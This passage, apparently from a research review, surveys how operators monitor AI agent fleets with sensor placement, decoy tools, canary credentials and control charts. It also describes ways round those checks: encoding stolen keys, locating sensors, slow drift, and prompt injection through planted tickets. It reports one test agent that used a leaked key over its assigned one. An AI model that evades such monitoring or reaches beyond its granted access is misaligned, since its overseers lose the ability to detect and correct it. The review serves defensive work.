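If the operator does have a map, the simplest approach is to monitor the points with the most contacts. In Singapore, monitoring the best-connected passengers gave longer lead times than monitoring friends. Narrowing the group to fewer, even better-connected passengers lengthened the average lead time but made it less predictable between outbreaks. Groups with few contacts became infected later than the population as a whole, so monitoring them would have been worse than monitoring a random sample.

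In a network with one-way links, the operator also has to decide whether to choose sensors by their incoming or outgoing links. In *Spread of pathogens in the patient transfer network of US hospitals*, Fernández-Gracia, Onnela and colleagues (2015) compared hospitals that receive patients from many others with hospitals that send them to many others. They used data on about 936,000 transfers of older patients between 5,667 hospitals, along with records of infections with the bacterium *C. difficile*. For each method, they found the most efficient number of hospitals to monitor.

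| How they chose the hospitals | Number monitored | Share of all hospitals | Share of cases detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receive from many hospitals | 108 | 1.9% | 78% |
| Send to many hospitals | 167 | 2.9% | 81% |
| Random | 332 | 5.9% | 84% |

Choosing hospitals at random required about three times as many hospitals as the best method and found slightly more cases. But the calculation makes the generous assumption that each monitored hospital detects every infected patient in its own wards and in every hospital it exchanges patients with, which favours hospitals with many connections. A monitor on one AI agent would not normally record what the agent's contacts do. The assumption fits a shared service better, since a monitor there records the requests of many agents.

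It makes sense that receiving points have an advantage, because a sensor has to be where attacks arrive, and a point that sends to many others may spread attacks widely without receiving many. *Wiggins* (Mahmoody, Riondato and Upfal, 2015) draws the same distinction for information on social networks. Advertisers look for people whose messages reach many others, while an observer who wants to catch news early should watch the people who receive most of the news.

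Shao and colleagues chose sensors by simulating many outbreaks, counting how many steps each person was from the source of the infection, and picking people with a low average. In a faster version, they counted only the people through whom every path from the source to a given person must pass. A credential store has this role in any attack that needs a key from it. Shao and colleagues report up to 22 days more lead time than competing methods in simulations of six large US cities. Sen and colleagues note, though, that the friend method still did better on the star-like Oregon graph, and that Shao's methods require a map of the whole network.

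A middle course is to consider the quality of a point's contacts as well as their number. Sen and colleagues give each point a score that rises with the scores of its neighbours, so a contact with a well-connected point counts for more than a contact with an isolated one. They start with equal scores and update them until their proportions stop changing. They report a substantial improvement over existing methods in tests on synthetic and real networks.

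No single method is best in all circumstances. *Disease Surveillance on Complex Social Networks* compares the most connected people, random people and friends of random people as sensors on three networks for five goals, including early detection of an outbreak and of its peak. When each case infected few others, the most connected people gave the earliest and most accurate information about the start and the peak. But they could be misleading when the disease spread easily, when nobody knew how easily it spread, or when the network consisted of separate communities.

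A company's agents are likely to form separate communities. Suppose the software company's coding agents exchange far more messages than its customer support agents. The ten busiest agents might all be coding agents, and if only those ten had sensors, an attack that stayed among the support agents would raise no alert. The greedy algorithm would avoid this mistake if the list of scenarios included attacks on both groups.

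### The network inside an agent fleet

No published study appears to have tested sensor placement in a fleet of AI agents. The available measurements come from students, hospitals, bus passengers and simulated cities, so they apply to a fleet only to the extent that its structure resembles those settings.

In a fleet, the connections are the things that agents share, such as files and tools.

| Shared point | How it connects agents | What a sensor there would miss |
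|---|---|---|
| Tool | A tampered tool affects every agent that calls it | Instructions hidden in tickets |
| Package cache | Many hosts install the same tampered library | Attacks that install nothing |
| Credential store | Hijacked agents request keys from the same place | Keys that agents find in files |
| Message channel | One agent's text carries instructions to others | Agents that do not use the channel |
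| Host | Agents on one machine may share files | Activity on all other hosts |

The software company's fleet resembles the star-like Oregon graph more than the Miami one, because all its agents use the same three services. The friend method would therefore find the shared services quickly. If a typical agent had regular contact with the three services and two other agents, a randomly picked contact would be a shared service 60% of the time.

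A shared service is a good place for a sensor only if the attack leaves a recognisable trace there. A hijacked agent that requests its usual keys would look normal at the credential store, but a sensor on its host might record it opening files unrelated to its task. The company should therefore score each position by the attacks a sensor there would detect, because the number of agents that pass through it is only a rough guide.

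The map also has to include connections that nobody planned. In the July 2026 incident, agents used a package repository as a message board, which a diagram of the intended system would not have shown. Logging which agents write to a shared resource and which later read from it would reveal more of these routes. The map will need frequent updates because an agent's contacts can change with each task.

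A company could test a sensor placement before relying on it. It could simulate attacks along the connections recorded in one month's logs and use the results to choose the sensors. It could then simulate different attacks on the next month's logs and check whether the chosen sensors gave earlier warning than a random set of the same size. If they did not, the company would know that its map was wrong or out of date.

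### When the attacker knows where the sensors are

An average score is suitable if attacks do not depend on where the sensors are placed. But an attacker who knows the placement will choose the route the sensors cover worst. Krause and colleagues therefore also define a worst-case score, the placement's lowest score in any scenario, which they consider far more relevant to computer security than the average.

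The greedy algorithm can fail completely on this measure. In the example with five scenarios, every position misses at least one attack on its own, so all of them have a worst-case score of zero and the algorithm has no basis for choosing among them. If it starts with the host, no second sensor can cover the other four scenarios and the score remains zero, even though the cache and the queue together would have covered all five.

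Krause and colleagues developed an algorithm called SATURATE for this problem. It finds a placement whose worst-case score is at least as high as the best possible with k sensors, but it may use slightly more than k sensors.

They also consider attackers who disable sensors. The defender then looks for the placement that works best after the attacker has disabled the most useful sensors, which can change where a sensor is worth placing. In the same example, a third sensor at the credential store adds nothing while the sensors at the cache and the queue both work. But if the attacker can disable any one of the three, the remaining two still cover at least four scenarios. Without the third sensor, the company could be left covering only three scenarios. Putting the third sensor on the host instead would not help in the worst case, because if the attacker disabled the queue's sensor, the other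 two would cover only scenarios 1, 2 and 3.

A company can also move its sensors or check different positions at different times. Mahmoody and colleagues studied an observer who can check only a few points at each step. Their algorithm gives each point a probability of being checked, with higher probabilities for points that receive a lot of information. They measure the cost of a schedule by the average value of the news it has not yet found:

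cost = Σ π(S) / (1 − θ(1 − p(S))^c)

Each item of news reaches some set of points S, and π(S) is the chance that such an item appears at each step. The probability that a single check falls on one of those points is p(S), c is the number of checks per step, and θ sets how quickly news loses its value. The researchers proved that every local minimum of this cost is also a global minimum, so an algorithm can find the best schedule by improving an initial one step by step.

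Suppose an attack leaves traces at points that together receive 10% of a company's checks. If reviewers make five checks an hour, they have about a 41% chance of finding the attack each hour. However, the schedule assumes that attackers do not adapt to it.

Game theory can account for an attacker who responds to sensor placement. Suppose the company can monitor either its credential store or its release system, but not both. An undetected attack would cost $300,000 on the store and $100,000 on the release system. A sensor on the targeted system would stop the attack without loss.

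| | Attack on credential store | Attack on release system |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor on credential store | $0 | $100,000 |
| Sensor on release system | $300,000 | $0 |

If the company always monitors the credential store, the attacker will choose the release system and the company will lose $100,000. The company can reduce its expected loss by choosing the sensor's position at random each day. Let q be the probability that it monitors the store. An attack on the store then costs the company $300,000 × (1 − q) on average, and an attack on the release system costs $100,000 × q. The company should make these losses equal, because otherwise the attacker would choose the more damaging target. They are equal when q = 75%, which makes the expected loss $75,000 whichever target the attacker picks. The attacker's best strategy is to attack the store 25% of the time and the release system 75% of the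 time, which keeps the expected loss at $75,000 wherever the company puts its sensor.

The probabilities matter. If the company chose the sensor's location by coin toss each day, the attacker would always target the credential store, and the expected loss would be $150,000, which is worse than if the sensor stayed at the store permanently.

Randomising also works only if the attacker can't find out where the sensor is that day. If a compromised agent could locate it before acting, the attacker would always choose the unmonitored target. The expected loss under the 75% strategy would then be $150,000 instead of $75,000, and the company would again do better to leave the sensor at the store.

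## Do AI agents touch decoys, and how must a decoy be built?

AI agents touched decoys in most published tests, but not all. Contact depended mainly on whether the decoy lay on the agent's route to its goal and how widely the agent searched. In nearly all the tests, the agent played an outside attacker. Researchers have studied hijacked agents that belong to the organisation itself far less, although fleet operators need to know about that case too.

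### One decoy tool, step by step

Zeltser, in *Build a Decoy MCP Server to Catch AI Agent Attackers*, gives working code for a decoy tool. An agent finds its MCP servers in a configuration file that lists their names and web addresses. Next to the genuine entry for GitHub, a code-hosting service, Zeltser adds a fake one named "vault". Its address leads to a small program that imitates an MCP server and sends the security team an alert at each of three steps:

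1. A client connects. The program introduces itself as "vault" and gives a version number, as a real server would. The alert records the client's network address and the name of its software.
2. The client asks which tools are available. The program offers "secrets_vault_read", which supposedly reads production secrets, and "production_db_query", which supposedly queries the production database. Each has a description and a list of required inputs, so it looks like any other tool to an agent.
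3. The client calls a tool. The alert now also includes the tool's name and the exact inputs.

A call to "secrets_vault_read" returns a fake key for Amazon's cloud service, AWS. Any other call returns an access-denied message, which Zeltser expects an attacker to mistake for an ordinary security control. In his sample alert, a client that identifies itself as Claude Code used the database tool to search for users with "@admin" in their email addresses. A call is more informative than a request for the tool list because it shows what someone wants, not just that they are looking around. Zeltser advises cleaning the inputs before forwarding them, because an attacker could hide injected instructions in them.

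Zeltser designed this decoy for an intruder who breaks into a developer's machine and reads the configuration file. The developer's own agent reads the same file, so it would connect to the decoy in every session and raise false alarms. He prevents this by disabling the fake server in the agent's settings. But this also removes the fake tools from the agent's list, so the decoy will probably miss the agent if a planted ticket later hijacks it. To monitor the agent, a company has to leave the fake tools in its list and alert only when one is called, since every session begins with a connection and a request for the list.

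Decoy's *Anatomy of a tripwire* describes a commercial product that installs fake tools beside an agent's real ones. By default, each installation gets its own selection of six from a pool of more than 40, which includes "vault_unseal" and "export_ssl_private_keys". When an agent calls a fake tool, the product logs the session, the exact inputs, the surrounding tool calls and, where possible, the prompt that led to the call.

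Decoy claims that the varied selection of fake tools shows which installation raised an alert. In a large fleet, the tool's name would not be enough to identify the installation. If each installation has six of the 40 fake tools, each tool would appear on about 15% of installations, or 75 of the software company's 500 hosts, so the team would also need the session details. Decoy also argues that attackers can't memorise which tools to avoid, but anyone can install the package, so an attacker could presumably list the whole pool.

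Designers disagree about what to call a fake tool. Zeltser recommends names that sound like internal services, because generic ones feel like bait. Rassul and Rashid instead use names such as "exfiltrate_data_to_attacker_server", which are so obviously malicious that an uncompromised agent should never call the tools by accident. A plausible name should attract more hijacked agents but may also attract more uncompromised ones. None of the tests described below compares the two approaches.

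### One canary credential, step by step

The fake AWS key in Zeltser's decoy can itself be a canary credential. The security team then gets one alert when someone calls the tool and another when someone tries the key.

Suppose the software company plants a canary key on host 317, in the file where AWS programs normally look for credentials. An agent that opens the file sees a key identifier and a secret in the usual format. The alert comes only when someone tries to use the key with AWS, which refuses and logs the attempt. The alert identifies the key and usually includes the network address the attempt came from.

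Because each host has a different key, the company can look up the leaked key and see that it came from host 317. If all 500 hosts had the same key, the alert would show that a key had leaked but not from where. The network address behind the attempt to use the key might not help, because it could belong to an attacker's server. But if the attempt came from host 12, the key must have travelled there from host 317, perhaps through a message channel the agents share.

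A key for each host still leaves twenty agents as suspects. A key for each agent would narrow the search to one, if the agents can't read each other's files. The company also has to keep an accurate record of where each key belongs. If it copies host 317 to create new hosts, all the copies will contain the same key.

Tracebit, which sells decoys, says it can automatically give a unique canary credential to every pod (a small group of containers that run together). It suggests that the agents that broke into a package repository at the start of the July 2026 incident could easily have found these credentials. This is a vendor's reconstruction, and nobody knows whether the agents would have tried to use them.

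A monitor on the agent's tool calls can catch a stolen canary key before anyone tries it on AWS. Rassul and Rashid check every outgoing call for their fake values before the tool runs, so the monitor can raise an alert when an agent puts a key into an email to an outsider. An agent that encoded the key first would probably get past a monitor that searches only for the exact text.

Where to place a decoy depends partly on where agents look. *Honeypots for AI Agents* notes that canaries belong where tools naturally search for credentials, and that an agent with a custom configuration path will miss them. Agents also read some sensitive locations during ordinary work. Sophos, a security company, describes a coding agent that set off a rule against credential theft by decrypting credentials stored in a browser. The agent was almost certainly just automating a browser session. In a location like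 this, alerting when a planted credential is used would cause far fewer false alarms than alerting when it is read.

### Decoys beside the route and on it

*Optional Traps* tested how much a decoy's position matters. Raditio Ghifiardi, an independent researcher, built a mock web service with synthetic records. An agent playing the attacker had to export the records by sending requests to the service, and the export required a valid key. A debug page, included as a deliberate weakness, displayed the real key.

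In Study 1, Ghifiardi placed decoys beside this route, including a backup file that contained a canary key and an internal service that looked outdated. He advertised the service in two files that describe a site's pages and functions. In an "adaptive" version, the service also returned endless links to further pages. The attacker was a model with 9.7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

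The agent ignored every decoy. In both the static and the adaptive version, it read the real key on the debug page and exported the records after six requests, in about a minute. The only attack that failed was in a session without decoys, where the agent also found the key but kept trying the wrong address for the export until its time ran out.

Study 1 shows that an agent can bypass decoys, but it gives little evidence of how often this happens, because Ghifiardi ran each version once. The two sessions with decoys used the same random seed and the same number of requests and tokens, so they may have been practically the same run.

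A simple calculation shows why decoys beside the route are unreliable. Suppose that an attacker checks d decoys and one real key in random order and stops when it finds the real key. It avoids every decoy only if it happens to check the real key first, which has a probability of 1/(d + 1). The chance of an alert before the attacker gets the real key is therefore

d/(d + 1)

If an agent searched in random order, the chance of it touching a decoy before the real key would be 67% with two decoys and 90% with nine. But agents don't search in random order. If the real key is in the most obvious place, an agent may find it first however many decoys there are. If the company removes the real key, the agent keeps searching and has more chances to touch a decoy.

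In Study 2, Ghifiardi removed the real key and put a canary key in its place. He compared three versions of the debug page in 60 sessions with a model of 4 billion parameters:

| Debug page | Successful exports | Sessions in which the attacker lost access |
|---|---|---|
| Shows the real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Does not exist | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Shows a canary key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

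Removing the real key stopped every export, with or without a canary in its place, but the canary also made detection possible. In 19 of 20 sessions the agent tried the canary, and the gateway in front of the service then blocked the agent for 15 minutes. In the other session, the agent read the page with the canary but presented a different, unrecognised key, then repeatedly requested a page that didn't exist.

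Ghifiardi ran the sessions in sets of three that shared a task and random seed. All 20 pairs with different outcomes favoured the defended version over the unprotected one. If the defence had made no difference, each of these pairs would have been equally likely to favour either version, and the probability of all 20 favouring the same one would have been 2 × (1/2)^20, or about two in a million. The two versions without the real key had identical results, so the study gives no evidence that the canary prevented anything by itself.

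The comparison with a page containing no key shows that closing the leak was enough to cut exports from 20 to none. Without that comparison, the drop would have looked like a success for deception.

The task told the agent which pages to use to find a key and export the records, which makes the high rate of canary use less surprising. The study therefore measured whether an agent uses a planted key when sent straight to it, not whether it would have found the page unaided. The sample is also small. The agent used the canary in 19 of 20 sessions, but the true rate for this model and task could plausibly be as low as 76%. There were no exports in 20 sessions, but the true success rate of attacks could still be as high as 16%.

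### Revoking access, and the legitimate agent that took the bait

Study 3 of *Optional Traps* measured how quickly a touched decoy can lead to a response. Ghifiardi ran OpenCanary on a machine in Google's cloud. OpenCanary is an open-source decoy program that can imitate a login service. He gave the attacking client a valid key, so that only an alert could stop it. The client logged in to the decoy and then tried to export the records.

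The service refused the export within 303 milliseconds of the start of the login, while a separate legitimate client completed all 100 of its requests. The gateway also rejected a forged alert from the attacker and a repeat of a genuine one. The response was far faster than an alert from an AWS canary, which can take up to 30 minutes, because the sensor reported directly to the gateway. But a script ran the steps in a fixed order, so the test measured the alarm system and not the behaviour of an AI agent. Ghifiardi timed the response once for this version and once for an earlier one, which took 266 milliseconds.

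In Study 4, groups of agents attacked the service while one legitimate agent used it. Each agent had its own identity, so the gateway could block one without affecting the others. Ghifiardi ran one scripted test and three with AI models.

- With the 4-billion-parameter model, the gateway blocked five of the six agents, including the legitimate one.
- With the 9.7-billion-parameter model and a three-minute limit, the agents ran out of time before any of them used the canary.
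- With the same 9.7-billion-parameter model and a larger budget, three of the five attackers used the canary and lost access 39 to 59 seconds after the service showed it to them. The gateway refused their next 58 requests. The legitimate agent saw the canary and did not use it.

No attacker exported any records, but in the last test all 90 export attempts went to an address that didn't exist, so they would have failed even without a canary. The last test is more useful as a comparison with Study 1, because the same model that had ignored decoys beside its route in that study now used one that had replaced the leak. The tasks differed and each was a single run, but the results fit the idea that a decoy's position matters.

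The legitimate agent in the test with the smaller model already had the correct key in its instructions. It opened the debug page anyway, used the key it found there instead, and lost access. Ghifiardi counts this as a false positive, since the agent was doing authorised work. An operator might still want the alert, because an agent that prefers a leaked key to its own would probably have used a real leaked key too. But the incident weakens Decoy's claim that zero false positives is a "mathematical property" of its fake tools, because that claim holds only if legitimate agents never touch them.

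All four studies used one mock service, and the agents ran on small models. Ghifiardi presents the results as laboratory findings and recommends tests with larger commercial models, several targets and realistic traffic from legitimate AI agents.

### How human experts behave around decoys

The best comparison with human attackers is the Tularosa Study, a controlled experiment with professional red-teamers, whom organisations hire to attack their own networks. *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) analysed results from 123 of them. Each spent a day attacking a copy of a simulated network with 50 real machines. About half the participants attacked a version that also contained 50 decoys. The researchers told some participants in both groups that there might be deception on the network.

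Every participant who faced decoys set off a decoy alert before reporting a successful attack on a real machine. Participants warned about deception set off their first alert sooner, after an average of about 12 minutes, compared with about 21 minutes for the others. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues think the warned participants went looking for the deception.

The warning did change how far participants went. A single network packet reaching a decoy was enough to trigger the mildest type of alert, so a routine network scan would trigger it. Attempts to log in to a decoy were much rarer. Without a warning, 22 of 30 people made at least one attempt, compared with 11 of 30 with a warning. How often attackers "touch" decoys therefore depends heavily on what the sensor counts as a touch.

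These decoys would have been hard to avoid because they made up half of the network. Someone who tried five machines at random would have missed all the decoys only 3% of the time. If the software company added ten decoy hosts to its 500 real ones, an attacker who tried five at random would have only about a 9% chance of touching a decoy. The participants were also told to collect as much information about the network as they could, which encouraged a wide search. By contrast, the agent in Study 1 of *Optional Traps* had one specific goal and stopped once it reached that goal.

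Unlike in *Optional Traps*, decoys in the Tularosa Study appeared to make attacks less successful. Participants without decoys or a warning reported an average of 8.4 successful attacks, compared with 1.9 for those with both. In *The Moonraker Study*, Shade, Rogers and colleagues similarly found that deception on the attacked machines prevented human participants from completing a data-theft task. These results are compatible with those of *Optional Traps*. The real machines in the Tularosa Study kept their weaknesses, so spending time on decoys left participants less time to exploit those weaknesses. In Study 2 of *Optional Traps*, hardening had already removed the weakness, so there was no attack left for the decoy to prevent.

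Only one participant correctly identified any of the decoys, even though the decoys did nothing except answer scans. That participant also mistook several real machines for decoys. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues caution that participants had much less time than in typical engagements and faced no real consequences for being caught.

### AI attackers that search widely

Tracebit ran a larger test with more capable models, though it has a commercial interest in the result. *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries* describes 59 attacks on Tracebit's replica of an AWS environment. The attacks used a variant of ARTEX, an open-source framework that directs a team of AI agents towards a goal. Real attackers have also used ARTEX. The agents began with limited permissions and tried to gain more or reach protected data.

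The agents touched a canary in all 59 runs:

| Model | Median time to first canary touch | Runs that reached a goal | Median time to first goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | 1 min 31 s | 1 of 10 | 12 min 22 s |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1 min 46 s | 2 of 10 | 19 min 10 s |
| GLM-5.3 | 2 min 43 s | 5 of 9 | 48 min 18 s |
| Kimi K3 | 3 min 54 s | 1 of 10 | 34 min 4 s |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 4 min 6 s | 2 of 10 | 39 min 13 s |
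| GPT-6 Astra | 12 min 36 s | 0 of 10 | None reached |

A result of 59 out of 59 would be unlikely if the true contact rate in this environment were below 95%, but the rate may not apply elsewhere. The runs also contained nine "context bombs", traps meant to influence an agent's decisions, so we can't tell from them how the agents would have behaved with canaries alone. The traps may also have lengthened the time between the first alert and the attacker's success. Agents reached a goal in 58 out of 60 runs without the traps, compared with 11 out of 59 with them.

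ARTEX agents are easy to catch with decoys because they test so many assets. One screenshot in Tracebit's account shows that the agents had tested 248 of 349 known assets. If three canaries were placed at random, an attacker testing that share of assets at random would miss all three only about 2% of the time. Tracebit reports that, according to Google's incident responders, frameworks like ARTEX sacrifice stealth for speed. A slower attacker that checks only a few promising places would be harder to catch.

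In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026) combined decoys with sensors on likely targets. An AI model read a web application's source code, predicted where attackers would strike, and planned fake pages and credentials. A router monitored each client. When a client touched a decoy or attacked a predicted weak point, the router redirected all of that client's later requests to an isolated copy of the application.

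ARTEX compromised the real application in 20 of 40 tasks without this defence and in none of the 31 valid runs with it. On 20 new tasks, its successes fell from 15 to zero. Claude Opus 4.8, which was used to develop the defence, succeeded in 26 of 40 tasks without it and five with it. The attackers touched decoys even though they had been instructed to be sceptical of convenient shortcuts.

The router identified ARTEX after a median of five or six requests, in less than half a minute. Across the 51 valid runs on both sets of tasks, the decisive signal was an attack on a predicted weak point in 28 runs and contact with a decoy or fake page in the other 23. Watching the places that attackers need to reach therefore provided the decisive signal slightly more often than planting fakes, but the decoys helped when the prediction was wrong. In six tasks that ARTEX had succeeded at without a defence,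 the AI model failed to predict the vulnerable part of the application. The router still caught ARTEX each time through a decoy or an attack elsewhere, although in one task this took more than 31,000 requests.

This experiment can't show what the deception itself prevented, because Roh and colleagues did not test a version that blocked clients after the same signals. They acknowledge that blocking might have worked as well. Routing was also easier than it would be in practice, because each attacker kept a single identity throughout.

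Roh and colleagues also summarise two systems that leave the real weakness open and try to lure the agent away from it. AgentTrap, which places decoys beside the vulnerable page, reduced attack success only from 95.8% to 79.2%. AgentSnare leaves a trail of clues to a fake host, and its developers reported no successful attack on the real target in 15 tasks. According to *Say Shibboleth* (2026), AgentSnare chooses its fake files and services during the attack, based on the agent's earlier actions. A decoy beside the original route can therefore work if the defender can steer the agent towards it.

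Other systems add prompt injection to their decoys. Mantis, for example, plants instructions that derail an attacking agent or turn it against its operator's machine. *Say Shibboleth* notes that developers increasingly train models to resist such instructions. An ordinary fake key does not depend on injected instructions, although agents can learn to recognise decoys too.

### Tests on an organisation's own agents

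An attacker's agent usually has to explore because it arrives without knowing the system. A hijacked agent already has tools, credentials and files, and the attacker's instructions may specify exactly which tool to use, so it can do serious damage without searching. The contact rates from ARTEX and the Tularosa Study therefore probably overestimate how often hijacked agents would touch a decoy.

Rassul and Rashid's test comes closest to this case. Their agent works for a legitimate user, and the attack arrives in the results its tools return. Together, the checks for fake tools, fake values and unapproved inputs add less than 50 milliseconds to each tool call.

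Rassul and Rashid need more than decoys because only the list of approved accounts would reveal the bank transfer described earlier. The hijacked agent can send the money with the genuine transfer tool, so it has no reason to call a fake tool or use a fake password. Decoys are more likely to catch an agent instructed to steal all user data, because the decoy tool "export_all_user_data" looks like the most direct way to do it.

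Munirathinam (2026), in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, describes a similar detector, with fake tools such as "admin_shell" and "system_key_dump". He claims that a call to one of them identifies an injection with 100% precision, but his evidence is twenty unit tests that check whether the software recognises a call when one occurs. They don't measure how often hijacked or honest agents call the tools. The detector can also raise an alert when a fake tool's name appears in text an agent reads, so a security manual that listed the names could set it off.

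Companies that test their agents before deployment could use canaries to measure how far the agents stray. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) proposes hiding random values in parts of a test environment that an honest agent has no reason to read. An agent that later reproduces one of these values has gone somewhere it shouldn't have, and the paper advises against trusting its score. Operators could use the same method in a deployed fleet, for example by placing a different value in each directory outside an agent's project.

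*Optional Traps* adds one observation about honest agents, from its legitimate agent, but published tests provide very little evidence about agents with tampered tools or hidden behaviour in their models. A fleet operator could fill part of this gap by planting harmless test instructions in its own tickets and counting how many agents obey them, how many touch a decoy, and how many obey without touching a decoy.

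### Putting a decoy on the path

The most reliable decoys in these tests replaced something the attacker needed. An operator can build one by finding a real weakness, such as an administrator's key in an old configuration file, removing the key, and then putting a canary key in the same file. Removing the real key first matters because an agent that finds it doesn't need the canary.

Different attacks call for different decoys, and some decoys are more likely than others to catch honest agents:

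| What the hijacked agent wants | Decoy on its path | Honest agents that might touch it |
|---|---|---|
| More access | Canary key that replaces a real one in an old file | Agents looking for a quick way to finish a task |
| Customer data | Fake record in the real customer table | Agents that export the whole table for a report |
| Access to other hosts | Fake host in the list of connections | Agents that check every host for updates |
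| To damage the file it is editing | None | Not applicable |

These examples are untested. A decoy that attackers are likely to encounter is often also close to legitimate work, so an operator should look for places that attackers need and legitimate agents don't. A debug page with no current use is a better place than the main credentials file. Legitimate agents should also have working credentials for their tasks so that they have less reason to look for others, though this didn't stop the agent in Study 4.

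A decoy also has to look as if it belongs. Bridges and colleagues list common giveaways in fake computers, including unrealistic combinations of services, default user accounts and a lack of ordinary files. In one study they cite, researchers wrote 20 signatures for the default responses of open-source honeypots and used them to find more than 19,000 honeypots on the internet. A company that installs the same decoy everywhere without changing it risks having it recognized in the same way. A canary key should follow the naming and format of the company's real keys, and a fake tool should resemble the tools around it.

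Operators also need to know whether an agent saw the decoy, because an agent that didn't touch it may have seen it and left it alone or may never have come near it. *AgentLSD* (2026), a system for testing AI security agents with misleading clues, checks that each trap reaches the agent through the intended channel and uses decoy items to record contact. *InferD* (2026), a research honeypot that imitates AI infrastructure, stores the order of tool calls and their exact inputs, so investigators can see what an agent did before it reached the decoy.

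No decoy will catch an agent that damages only the file it is editing. An operator can detect such an agent only by examining what it does with its authorised tools and files.

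## Can unusual behaviour be detected when no decoy is touched?

Behavioural sensors can detect a compromised agent that never touches a decoy, but mainly when its behaviour changes suddenly or when the sensor can identify what the agent is connecting to. A slow change can look like ordinary learning, and a harmful action can look the same as authorised work. The evidence comes mostly from simulations and small tests.

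### What sensors can record outside the model

A sensor does not need access to the model's reasoning. An agent at the software company leaves at least five kinds of record while it works on a ticket:

| Record | What it shows | How an agent could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | Which tools the agent uses, with what inputs | Run a script that does many things in one call |
| Network destinations | Which outside services the host contacts | Send data through a service it may already use |
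| Identity requests | Which credentials the agent asks for | Use a key it found in a file |
| Spending | How much model use and computing the agent consumes | Keep the extra work small |
| Messages between agents | Who writes to whom, and what | Use a channel that nobody monitors |

Some records are much harder for an agent to avoid. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) studies how outsiders might detect AI systems operating beyond human control. It points to the kernel, the core of the operating system, which handles every request to open a file or start a program. A sensor there keeps recording even if the agent alters its own log. The paper also points to traffic between the agent and its model. Unless the model runs on the organisation's own hardware, the agent sends a request to an outside provider at every reasoning step.

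Records that agents cannot avoid creating may not be informative. The company's 10,000 agents contact their model provider all day, and a kernel record of an opened file does not show whether the ticket justified opening it. The company therefore needs a way to decide when a pattern is unusual.

### How a control chart works

A control chart compares each new measurement with limits calculated from earlier ones. Walter Shewhart described the method in a 1931 book on quality control in manufacturing.

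Suppose the 20 agents on one host make 52, 47, 50, 55, 49, 46, 53 and 48 credential requests in eight normal hours. The mean is 50. To measure the usual variation, the company subtracts the mean from each count, squares the differences and adds them up, which gives 68. It divides by seven, one less than the number of readings, and takes the square root. The result, about 3.1, is the standard deviation. The limits are

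mean ± k × standard deviation

With k at 3, the lower and upper limits are 40.6 and 59.4, so an hour with 63 requests raises an alarm and an hour with 57 does not. With k at 2, the upper limit falls to 56.2 and both hours raise an alarm.

If the readings follow a bell curve and the company knows the true mean and standard deviation, about 0.27% of normal readings fall outside the limits at k = 3. Eight hours give only a rough estimate of either number. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, give the false alarm rate for limits estimated from w earlier readings:

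P(|t| > k√(w/(w + 1)))

Here t follows Student's t-distribution with w − 1 degrees of freedom, a bell curve with heavier tails than the normal distribution. The false-alarm rate is about 2.5% for a baseline of eight readings and about 0.31% for 200. If the company charted all 500 hosts every hour, the eight-reading baseline would produce about 300 false alarms a day and the 200-reading baseline about 37.

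The company also has to decide which hours to include in the baseline. A fixed baseline always uses the same period. A moving baseline uses the most recent readings, so the limits change with the host's activity.

Suppose a compromised agent raises the host's hourly total by one request every five hours, from 50 to 70 over 100 hours. With the fixed baseline, the expected total passes the upper limit after about 47 hours. With a moving baseline of eight hours, the mean stays about one request behind the current total, so the rise would barely show on the chart. But if the total rose because customers were filing more tickets, the fixed baseline would cause repeated false alarms, which the moving baseline would avoid.

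### Charting a group of agents by their answers

Counting credential requests won't reveal that agents have started giving each other false information. Helm and colleagues therefore chart what the agents answer when a monitor questions them. Their method has five steps:

1. The monitor asks every agent the same questions at regular intervals.
2. A separate model turns each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, in which similar answers get similar numbers. If an agent answers a question several times, the monitor averages the results.
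3. The monitor calculates the distance between every two sets of answers, including sets from different agents and different times.
4. It draws a map with one point for each agent at each time, placing the points so that distances on the map match the distances between answers as closely as possible.
5. It compares the whole group of points at each time with the group at every other time, and reduces the result to a few numbers per time. In the experiments it was a single number, which goes on the control chart.

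The distance in the third step is

D = (1/M) × ‖X − Y‖

where M is the number of questions, X and Y are the two sets of embedded answers, and the double bars mean the square root of the sum of squared differences. In a toy case with two questions and one number per answer, an agent whose answers move from 0.2 and 0.5 to 0.5 and 0.9 has moved by ½ × √(0.3² + 0.4²), or 0.25. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers per answer.

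The final number can show that the group has changed, but not which agent caused it. The method calculates the maps from all time points together, including later ones, so the experiments tested it on completed histories, not on a live system.

### Fast and slow changes in simulation

In the default simulation, five agents running GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, share 50 questions. The correct answers to 40 of them never change. Each of the other ten, like a question about the weather, has a 4% chance of getting a new answer in every round. Each agent starts with the answers to a different part of the list and learns the rest by asking the others.

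Helm and colleagues showed that the agents have to keep learning, because those that kept their old answers fell to about 20% accuracy on the changing questions, no better than chance. Agents that favoured recent information did much better, but the number on the chart kept shifting, so a fixed baseline taken from rounds 100 to 300 produced repeated false alarms. A moving baseline of 200 rounds produced few.

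In the next test, one of the five agents was set to turn harmful at round 400. The probability that it gave a planted phrase instead of the real answer then rose to 75%. When the rise took ten rounds, the chart with the moving baseline raised several alarms in a row. When it took 800 rounds, the limits rose along with the readings and the chart raised few alarms. The slow attack also did more lasting damage. The other agents' accuracy partly recovered after the fast attack but settled at a lower level after the slow one.

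To measure how often this happens, Helm and colleagues ran 100 simulations with no attack, 100 with a fast attack over 100 rounds and 100 with a slow attack over 800 rounds. To save money, they replaced the language model with a simple rule. Under the rule, an agent gives the stored answer if it has one. If it has retrieved a planted phrase, it repeats the phrase 80% of the time, about as often as the real model did. Fast attacks caused clear spikes in alarms at k = 2, 3 and 5. At k = 5, the slow attack was almost indistinguishable from no attack.

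### What is proved and what is conjectured

Helm and colleagues prove that if readings jump to a new level and stay there, a moving baseline contains only the new level after w readings. The chance of an alarm is then the same as before the jump, so an operator who misses the first alarms gets no further warning of the jump.

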